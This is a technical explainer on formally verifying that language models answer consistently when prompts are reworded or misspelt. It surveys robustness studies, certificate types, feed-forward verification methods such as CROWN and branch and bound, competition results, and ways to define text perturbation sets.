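# Verifying that language models answer consistently when prompts change: what carries over from feed-forward network verification to transformers

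## What does it mean to verify that a language model answers consistently?

Neural network verification aims to prove what a trained network does on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested. Researchers developed its methods mainly for feed-forward networks, which pass numbers through a fixed series of layers from input to output. For an image classifier, a typical result is that no change to the pixels below a certain size can alter the label. A similar question for large language models is whether the answer stays the same when someone rewords a prompt, misspells a word or changes the layout without changing the request. Output consistency means that a model's output, or a stated feature of it, stays the same for every prompt in a given set, and verifying it means proving this for the whole set.

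Current models often answer inconsistently when a question is reworded. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, on medical questions. Rewordings such as changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", where X is a medical finding, changed answers more often than any other type in every model tested, even though the expected answer is the same. On a set of 500 questions, answers changed at a rate of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The study chose those questions because many models changed their answers on them, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

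### How much wording matters

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on text-only questions from two factual sets and two mathematics sets. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed any whose meaning had changed. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92 to 98% of a sample of about 1,250 pairs. Faghih and colleagues also turned off random sampling, so any change in an answer had to come from the change in wording.

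Average accuracy changed little, typically by 0 to 5 percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. For up to 23% of questions, the grade a model earned on most of the wordings differed from its grade on the original, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, had exactly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before and after paraphrasing, although its grade changed on 23% of the questions. These figures are approximate, since the paper's tables don't fully agree. For GPT-4.1 on school arithmetic, one table gives conflicting grades in 15% of paraphrase sets and another implies about 26%.

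Typing errors tend to do more damage than paraphrase. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) scrambled characters in arithmetic problems ("oderred" for "ordered"), and average accuracy over six test sets fell from 84.3% to 77.5%. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change, from a list including typos, deleted function words and stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. *Brittlebench* used an aggressive typo generator, which by default had a one-half chance of altering any given word, and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. More reasoning may not help much, though, since step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level changes only from 2.79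 to 2.38 points.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel models' inventions are. Across six wordings of a request to describe a creature from another planet, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. Each score is based on only ten responses, so some of the spread may be chance, and variety is not a fault in an open-ended task.

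### The problem stated

A text-only prompt makes a better running example than a medical image, and *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) includes one. The prompt asks which is larger and offers four options: A) 2^100, B) 10^30, C) they are equal, D) not enough information. The model must reply with the letter only. The right answer is A, since 2^100 is about 1.27 × 10^30. One of the paper's rewordings asks for the option that identifies the larger number and lists the same four choices. The model outputs shown below for this prompt are hypothetical.

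Let f be the model, x the original prompt and S(x) the perturbation set, meaning the set of changed prompts that the guarantee has to cover. The task is to prove that

for every x′ in S(x), the relation R(f(x), f(x′)) holds,

where R is the chosen notion of "consistent", for instance equality. Faghih and colleagues write the ideal as f(x) = f(T(x)) for any rewording T that preserves meaning. A verifier needs something more explicit than "any rewording that preserves meaning", such as a list of permitted synonyms or a region around the numbers that represent the words, because no program can enumerate or bound a set that nobody has defined. The function f also has to include everything else that shapes the output, such as earlier messages in the conversation and the rule for picking words. If that rule involves chance, the same prompt can produce two different texts and f(x) is no longer a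 single thing to compare.

For a classifier, verifying consistency comes down to one number, the margin. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest. The margin is the logit of the expected class minus the highest logit of any other class. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They look for the smallest margin that any input in the set can produce. If it is above zero, no input in the set changes the label.

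Testing can prove that a model answers consistently only if the set of rewordings is small enough to test in full. If S(x) contains six rewordings and f is deterministic, running all six is a proof. But if each word of a 20-word prompt has five acceptable forms, S(x) has 5^20 members, about 95 trillion, and checking them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 3,000 years. Testing a million of them could disprove consistency by finding a conflicting answer, but it could not prove consistency, because the untested prompts might still produce one.

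The number of failures a test finds also depends on the method used to write the variants. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of altering prompts on GPT-4o, using the same biomedical questions. At their most effective, the methods made the right answer disappear in 42.5%, 44.4% and 65.0% of cases. The last figure is for the paper's own method, which can delete a whole component of the prompt, so not all of its variants are harmless. Even so, someone who had used only one of the other two methods would have judged the model much more consistent. Recent work that found models stable includes a similar caution. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked its results on 262 reworded prompts and concludes that the check "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect".

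### Three forms of consistency

The strictest choice for R requires f(x′) and f(x) to match character for character. In the running example, a model that replies "A" to the original prompt and "A) 2^100" to the rewording fails this test, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a user.

A looser requirement compares answers after parsing. A parser a(·) extracts the part of the output that matters, and the model must satisfy a(f(x′)) = a(f(x)). Both replies above parse to A, so the model passes. This is usually the property people care about, but it depends on which differences the parser ignores. Faghih and colleagues treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, but a Python interpreter allows less variation. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks with stray spaces, models copied the spaces into variable names. Word-level changes of this kind cut the success rate of Qwen-32B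 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model's code would not run, whether or not its logic was correct.

The remaining form ignores the emitted text and compares probabilities. Before a model outputs anything, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and one can require that these probabilities barely move. A common measure of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

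KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), summed over the answers a,

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they separate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, apply it to clean and misspelt versions of a prompt and train models to make it small.

Neither of the last two forms implies the other. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.47 on the original prompt, and A 0.48 and B 0.50 on the rewording, with C and D at 0.01 throughout. The divergence is only about 0.002, but the most probable answer has changed from A to B. If A instead falls from 0.97 to 0.55 while B rises from 0.01 to 0.43, the answer is still A (and so is the text, if the model always emits the most probable letter), but the divergence is about 0.51, more than 250 times as large. A bound on the divergence does guarantee the same answer when the model starts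 out confident enough. By Pinsker's inequality, if KL(p‖q) is at most ε, the top answer cannot change as long as its probability on the original prompt exceeds the runner-up's by more than √(2ε).

None of these forms of consistency requires the answer to be right. A model that replies B to all six rewordings is consistent even if B is wrong. When Faghih and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B's grades changed least under rewording, on 1.8% of questions, but it declined to answer 97% of them and got only 0.4% right. Models that change their answers equally often can also lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano changed their labels at nearly the same rate, about 19.5%, under one type of perturbation, but Qwen lost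 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong label to another. Verifiers of classifiers commonly avoid this issue by starting from an input that the model already labels correctly, so that a proof of consistency around that input also proves correctness there.

### What counts as a guarantee

A certificate is a proof or a computed bound that shows a property holds for a whole perturbation set, with any probability of error stated. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

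Complete verification can take impractically long. Shi and colleagues note that finding the exact minimum margin is NP-hard even for a simple network of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so every known algorithm for it can be too slow in the worst case. Their verifier therefore computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is positive, no allowed change to the input can change the label. If it is negative, the network may be inconsistent or the bound may just be loose. The result doesn't show which, so a failure to certify is only weak evidence against a model.

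Three sorts of guarantee go by the name of certificate, and they differ in what they cover.

- **A proof over a set** concerns the model as it stands and covers every member of S(x), including the one prompt in 95 trillion that an adversary would look for.
- **A guarantee for a randomised model** comes from randomised smoothing, which replaces f by a new model g. To answer x, g changes the prompt at random many times, runs f on each version and returns the majority answer. Two similar prompts have largely overlapping clouds of random versions, so their vote shares cannot differ by much, and a large enough majority at x also fixes the winner at nearby prompts. The vote shares themselves come from sampling, which leaves a small, stated chance of error. The guarantee does not extend to the original f, which can still flip on a prompt where g is provably stable.
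- **A statistical certificate** keeps f but gives up on covering every prompt. One draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, counts how often consistency fails and computes a confidence interval for the failure rate. If 1,000 independent draws show no failure, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is roughly 0.05. If the draws came evenly from the 95 trillion variants above, that result is still compatible with more than 280 billion failing prompts.

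Which of these is enough depends on where the changed prompts come from. Prompts from ordinary users resemble draws from a distribution, though perhaps not the one that was sampled. An attacker searches for prompts that make the model answer inconsistently, so a low failure rate gives little assurance against one.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misspelling can change which tokens the prompt contains and how many there are. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and includes information about the token's position. After this step, the model keeps a running vector at every position, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, which each compute something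 from the stream and add the result back in.

The attention block is where information moves between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The output at i is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

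Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Each layer runs many such operations, called heads, in parallel. The feed-forward block is more like an older neural network. It processes each position separately, using matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Layer normalisation, which most recent designs apply just before each block, keeps the numbers in range. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

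Two families of transformer differ in what their logits represent. An encoder classifier lets every position attend to every other, runs once and produces one logit per class. The running example of Shi and colleagues is an encoder classifier with two classes. A decoder-only language model, the design behind most chatbots, lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while other decoding rules pick one at random.

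For a prompt that demands a single letter, the two families are nearly the same. The logits for A, B, C and D at the first generated position work like the four scores of a classifier. A positive lower bound on the margin of A over every other token certifies the reply under greedy decoding. Few real uses are this simple. Romanou and colleagues let models write up to 32,768 tokens before reading off the final letter. Each token becomes input for the next, so a guarantee about one token is not enough to guarantee the answer.

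## How are feed-forward and convolutional networks verified?

A feed-forward network alternates between affine and nonlinear steps. An affine step multiplies the current vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, giving z = Wh + b. A nonlinear step applies a function to each entry of z separately, most often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Convolutional networks have the same form, because sliding one small set of weights across an image is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. The last step is affine and produces the logits.

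For an image classifier, the perturbation set is usually a ball of all inputs x within distance ε of an original input x₀. If distance means the largest change to any single entry, the ball is a box in which each pixel can change by up to ε. To certify a label c, a verifier computes a lower bound on f_c(x) − f_j(x) over the whole ball for each rival label j. The smallest of these bounds is a lower bound on the margin. Each difference is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so the verifier can fold the subtraction into the final weight matrix. This gives a tighter bound than bounding the two logits separately, because logits often rise and fall together.

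A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to compare the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

At least one of the two units is always zero, so y equals |x| and its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose a classifier's margin is 1.5 − y. This margin never falls below 0.5, so the label is stable, but a verifier can prove this only if its upper bound on y is less than 1.5.

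### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU unit has two linear pieces, and is called active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to one affine function, and linear programming could find the smallest margin quickly. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Another NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions such as "a or b or not c". No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Verification is at least as hard because a ReLU network can represent such a list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when the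 example condition fails and 0 when it holds. Adding up one such unit per condition gives an output that is zero only if all the conditions hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make this output zero without giving a true-or-false solution, so the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. All these quantities can be zero at once exactly when the list has a solution, so a verifier that was always exact and fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

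This kind of translation also helps test verifiers for bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark for this purpose, with 100 networks made from random 3-SAT problems with known answers.

Verifying a network doesn't always take as long as the worst case. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It lets a candidate solution temporarily break some ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two states only when repairs aren't enough. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex proved properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 units, for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. One property was that a network always reports "clear of conflict"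 when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Even so, exact search remained slow. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network that size. Their method, CROWN, computes a guaranteed bound on the size of that change instead of the exact value. This took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Incomplete methods of this kind became the basis of most later verifiers.

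### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs, and the one that takes the least computation, is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to an affine step Wx + b lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

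In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. Each ReLU therefore lies in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the label is stable.

For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't record that both units depend on the same x. The same kind of error can occur wherever paths through a network rejoin, and later layers take the widened intervals as input. In a deep network not trained for verification, the final intervals are often too wide to prove anything.

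### Linear relaxation with backward substitution

CROWN keeps track of dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit just passes z on, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero, so in both cases the unit is already linear. The remaining units, whose inputs can take either sign, are called unstable. For these,

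αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope can be chosen freely.

The verifier then works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the quantity to be bounded as an affine function of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each hidden unit with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, units with positive coefficients get their upper lines and units with negative coefficients get their lower lines. For a lower bound, the choice is reversed.
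3. It substitutes z = Wh + b, which turns the expression into an affine function of the layer before.
4. It repeats these replacements until only the network's input remains, in the form a·x + k.

The maximum of a·x + k over a p-norm ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + k + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the box-shaped ball (p = ∞), ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The terms in x cancel and the lines sum to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5, which certifies the label. The terms cancel only because the verifier keeps the lines in terms of x until it adds them. If it first replaced each line with its maximum, it would get 1 for each unit and 2 for the sum, as with intervals.

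The lines require values of l and u for every hidden unit. CROWN computes them by running the same backward procedure on each hidden layer, from first to last, so deeper networks need many more passes. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, required a unit's upper and lower lines to have the same slope. Zhang and colleagues dropped that requirement and certified perturbations up to 26% larger. They also extended the method to smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, whose bounding lines are chords and tangents of the curve.

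### Optimised slopes

An unstable ReLU has one best upper line, but its best lower line depends on the rest of the network. In the example, the lower lines α₁x and −α₂x sum to (α₁ − α₂)x, which gives y a lower bound of −|α₁ − α₂| over [−1, 1]. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. If the margin were y + 0.5 instead of 1.5 − y, only the equal slopes, of these two choices, would certify the label.

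α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. This resembles training, except that the weights of the network stay constant and only the slopes change, in whichever direction raises the lower bound. Every combination of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without affecting soundness. The current version also adjusts the slopes behind the intermediate values of l and u, since narrower intervals for early units lead to tighter lines later on.

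### Branch and bound

When the best available bound doesn't decide the question, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Splitting the example at x = 0 makes it linear on each half. For x between 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(−x) is zero and y = x. For x between −1 and 0, the unit ReLU(x) is zero and y = −x. Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, then gives the exact range [0, 1] on both halves, which certifies the label.

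Optimised lines were exact in this example, but for most networks a gap remains between the lines and the true function. A small variation on the example, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), has a true maximum of 1 on the same interval, but the lowest upper bound that lines can give is 1.125. Splitting the interval at x = 0.5 lowers the bound to 1 on both sides.

A branch-and-bound verifier repeats this procedure. It computes a lower bound on the margin for each case, and a positive bound verifies the case. If the bound is negative, the verifier splits the case again, unless a search has found an actual input that changes the label, which disproves robustness. Splitting a case by halving the range of one input works well when there are only a few inputs, but achieves little when that input is one pixel among thousands. For larger networks, verifiers usually split on an unstable unit instead, treating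 its active and inactive states separately.

A split also adds a constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which excludes part of the input set. β-CROWN includes these constraints in the linear bounds through extra multipliers, which it optimises along with the slopes. It therefore need not solve a separate linear programme for each case, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. For ReLU networks, branch and bound is complete if the verifier, after fixing every unit, solves the remaining linear problem exactly. The number of cases can still reach 2^n, so the method is practical only when good bounds close most branches early.

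Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how much splitting can prove when the bounds are weak. It combined interval bound propagation with splits of the input range and proved 254 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winning tool. All of Agate's proofs were for networks with at most 100 inputs, and most of them had only 5 or 30.

### Zonotopes and exact solvers

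Some verifiers track shapes called zonotopes instead of bounding lines. A zonotope represents each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range over [−1, 1]. Affine steps transform it exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds one new unknown to cover the approximation error. In the example, with x = e₁, the units become 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4 and 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4. The e₁ terms cancel in the sum and leave 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4, whose range is exactly [0, 1]. Exact solvers have no approximation error but take longer. In mixed integer programming, every unstable unit gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and a general-purpose optimiser solves the whole problem. Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Reluplex, combine logical search over unit states with linear arithmetic. NeuralSAT, a recent example, also learns from contradictions so that it can skip other cases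 that would fail for the same reason. Many tools combine these approaches. The competition's winner uses mixed integer programming for smaller networks, with intervals from α-CROWN to narrow the search.

### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance, which is one property of one network. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances across 467 networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch and bound described above, came first. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it uses much the same methods as α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN also won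 in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked NeuralSAT second that year and PyRAT, a zonotope-based tool, third.

The overall share of instances solved depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the instances came from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN solved all the safeNLP instances, and without them its share falls to 91%. The table below uses results published by Ladner and colleagues to compare α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting.

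| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | fully connected | 4,000 | 100% | 76% |
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 100% | 49% |
| Malware classification | convolutional | 0.1–1.5 million | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 images | convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% | 17% |
| TinyImageNet images | convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 89% | 18% |
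| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional | not stated | 63% | 18% |

Results on ACAS Xu show how much verification has improved since Reluplex, which took from seconds to days and never finished some runs. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The comparison with SuperSimple slightly overstates the value of splitting, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the instances that basic CROWN could already prove. SuperSimple could therefore score there only by finding counterexamples.

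The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed a change to only one pixel. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of unstable units matters more, and it depends on the weights and the size of the perturbation the property allows. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes them harder to verify.

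Some of the hardest instances come from networks trained specifically to be verifiable. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six such networks. In its author's tests, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of these networks. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for one network. Factors other than verification also limit these guarantees. One of the networks classified 83.5% of images correctly, but only 66.0% were correct with a proof that no pixel change of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range could alter the label. A similar network for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were correct with a proof.

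Even a sound algorithm can have an unsound implementation. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for another established tool, nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite precision. The organisers now check counterexamples on a fixed software version and hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

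### Four assumptions behind these methods

The methods above depend most on the fact that, in feed-forward and convolutional networks, the layers between nonlinearities are affine, with weights that don't change with the input. Backward substitution works because substituting one affine function into another gives an affine function, with no loss of precision. Attention, however, multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values. All of these depend on the prompt, and a product of two varying quantities isn't affine.

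The methods also assume that each nonlinear function takes a single number as its input, so two lines can enclose it over an interval. Max-pooling layers in convolutional networks are an exception because they take the largest of several values, but they can be reduced to ReLU using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Softmax cannot be reduced to ReLU so simply, because each of its outputs depends on every attention score in the row.

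The output must also be deterministic. Apart from small rounding differences, this is true of a classifier that returns its highest-scoring label and of a language model under greedy decoding, but not of a language model that samples its words.

The verifier needs an input with a fixed number of entries, each with a range of possible values. Changing the brightness of an image's pixels doesn't change how many there are, but a misspelling can change how many tokens a prompt contains. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by starting verification after a separate language model has turned each sentence into a vector. The verifier receives a 30-dimensional box that encloses the vectors of a sentence and its sampled rewordings. A proof then covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover a new rewording whose vector falls outside the box.

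## How can changes to a prompt be described so that a verifier can cover them all?

Editing a prompt replaces, adds or removes whole tokens, each with its own fixed embedding, so a prompt can't change slightly in the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. A verifier for text needs a perturbation set that contains the changes people actually make and has a shape that its bounds can handle. The main candidates are a ball around the embeddings, a list of synonyms for each word, a limit on the number of edits, a set of templates, and free paraphrase.

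### A ball around the embeddings

The description closest to the one for images lets the embeddings themselves move. Shi and colleagues choose a set P of positions in the input and a radius ε. Their perturbation set contains every sequence of vectors x′ for which

‖x′_i − x_i‖_p ≤ ε for each position i in P, and x′_i = x_i everywhere else.

This suits the linear bounds described earlier. A verifier can also search for the largest ε at which its proof succeeds and report it as a measure of robustness. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) still defines the problem in essentially this way.

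La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers borrowed this notion from computer vision and that it fits language badly. A vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are isolated points, and almost no point in a ball corresponds to a token. The verifier has to cover the whole ball anyway. Suppose the nearest synonym of "larger" is at distance 1 and the model handles it correctly, but the answer changes in a small region 0.3 away that contains no words. The verifier then cannot certify any ball with a radius above 0.3, so it cannot certify the substitution, even though it is harmless.

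The ball also leaves out most natural paraphrases. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's example is "the movie was good". A ball around its embeddings might include "the film was nice", but a certificate for that ball doesn't cover "an enjoyable thriller". That phrase has three words instead of four, so the formula above doesn't define its distance from the original. Third, words with opposite meanings can have nearby embeddings. Embeddings reflect the contexts words appear in, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar ones. If a ball around "good" is wide enough to include "bad", no accurate sentiment classifier can pass verification.

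A ball doesn't need to match the set of real substitutions as long as it contains them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska themselves prove that robustness over a whole ball implies robustness for every real word inside it. Liu and colleagues defend certified radii on this ground, because a proof for radius ε rules out any successful synonym attack within that radius. Such a proof is useful only if ε is large enough to reach real synonyms. If the nearest synonym is 0.5 away, a certified radius of 0.1 covers no substitutions. A radius is therefore hard to interpret when reported without the distances to actual synonyms.

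La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested whether training for robustness in a ball helps with harder language. They used interval bound propagation to train small networks on film reviews and tested them on sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. These networks mostly did no better than ordinary ones. The training lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks on mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%, although it raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on negation from 38% to 50%. This is weak evidence against wider balls, because the balls tested probably contained few words other than the original. Their radii were 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across.

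### A list of synonyms for each word

A more direct approach is to start from the permitted words. Let L_i be a list that contains the word at position i and its allowed replacements. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = {x′ : x′_i is in L_i for every position i}.

If each word in a ten-word prompt can be kept or replaced with one of eight synonyms, there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible prompts. The film reviews that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) had a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271.

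The quality of a certificate depends on how the lists of allowed replacements were made. Jia and colleagues listed up to eight nearest neighbours of each word, using word vectors that keep antonyms far apart. At test time they also removed replacements to which a language model gave too low a probability in context. Every replacement had to be a neighbour of the original word, because meaning drifts when synonyms are replaced by their own synonyms. When they followed such chains to the end, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Giving all linked synonyms the same embedding is therefore not a usable shortcut, because the model couldn't tell "good" from "terrible".

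### Boxes instead of enumeration

A verifier can avoid listing all the combinations by enclosing each word's options in a box. If φ(w)_j is entry j of the embedding of word w, the bounds at position i are

l_ij = the smallest φ(w)_j over all w in L_i, and u_ij = the largest.

The words at different positions vary independently, so one box per position covers every combination. For the ten-word prompt, the verifier reads 90 embeddings and then bounds the network's output once, instead of running the network on each of the 3.5 billion prompts. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, all of these prompts get the same answer.

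A box covers more than the listed words, because it lets each entry of the embedding vary separately. The prompt in the running example is a question about which of two numbers is larger. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with "larger" at (1, 3), "bigger" at (2, 2) and "greater" at (3, 1). The smallest box around them lets both entries range from 1 to 3. A neuron that adds the two entries outputs 4 for all three words, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 2 to 6. The box may also contain words that aren't on the list. If "smaller" were at (3, 3), the verifier would have to prove that the model still replies A when "smaller" replaces "larger" in the prompt. The right answer would then be B, so the verifier could never certify a model that answers both questions correctly.

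The amount of slack depends on the coordinates. If the embeddings instead stored the sum and difference of the two entries, the three words would be at (4, −2), (4, 0) and (4, 2). The box would shrink to a line, and "smaller", now at (6, 0), would be outside it. Jia and colleagues used this by adding a learned layer that transforms each word's vector before the verifier draws the boxes. When they left out this layer, or drew the boxes before it, they couldn't train a convolutional model to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

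Boxes cover more unneeded points when the description limits how many words can change. If at most two words of a ten-word prompt may change, the boxes still contain prompts in which all ten change. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used a tighter shape for this case. They list the M variants that differ from the original input x₀ by one substitution. To cover up to δ substitutions, they move each variant δ times as far from x₀ and take all weighted averages of the resulting points and x₀.

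This shape contains every permitted prompt. For example, if two substitutions at different positions change x₀ by d₁ and d₂, the new input x₀ + d₁ + d₂ is halfway between x₀ + 2d₁ and x₀ + 2d₂. The verifier only has to pass the M + 1 corner points through the first layer, record the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and pass those intervals through the remaining layers. The bounds are still somewhat loose, because when δ is more than 1 the corners lie farther from x₀ than the real synonyms do.

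### The first certified text models

Jia et al. and Huang et al. both published in September 2019, a few months before the first transformer verifier. Both teams used interval bounds in training as well as verification. Their training loss combined the ordinary error on a sentence with an upper bound on the error for any permitted variant, so the networks learned weights that kept the intervals narrow.

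Jia and colleagues trained three sentiment classifiers on IMDB film reviews. One averaged the word vectors, one was convolutional, and one was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state. The table gives results for 1,000 test reviews. The attack used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of synonyms that make the model misclassify a review. The share of reviews that a model classifies correctly under every permitted substitution lies between the share certified correct and the share it classifies correctly under attack.

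| Model | Normal training: correct under attack | Normal training: certified | Training with bounds: correct under attack | Training with bounds: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

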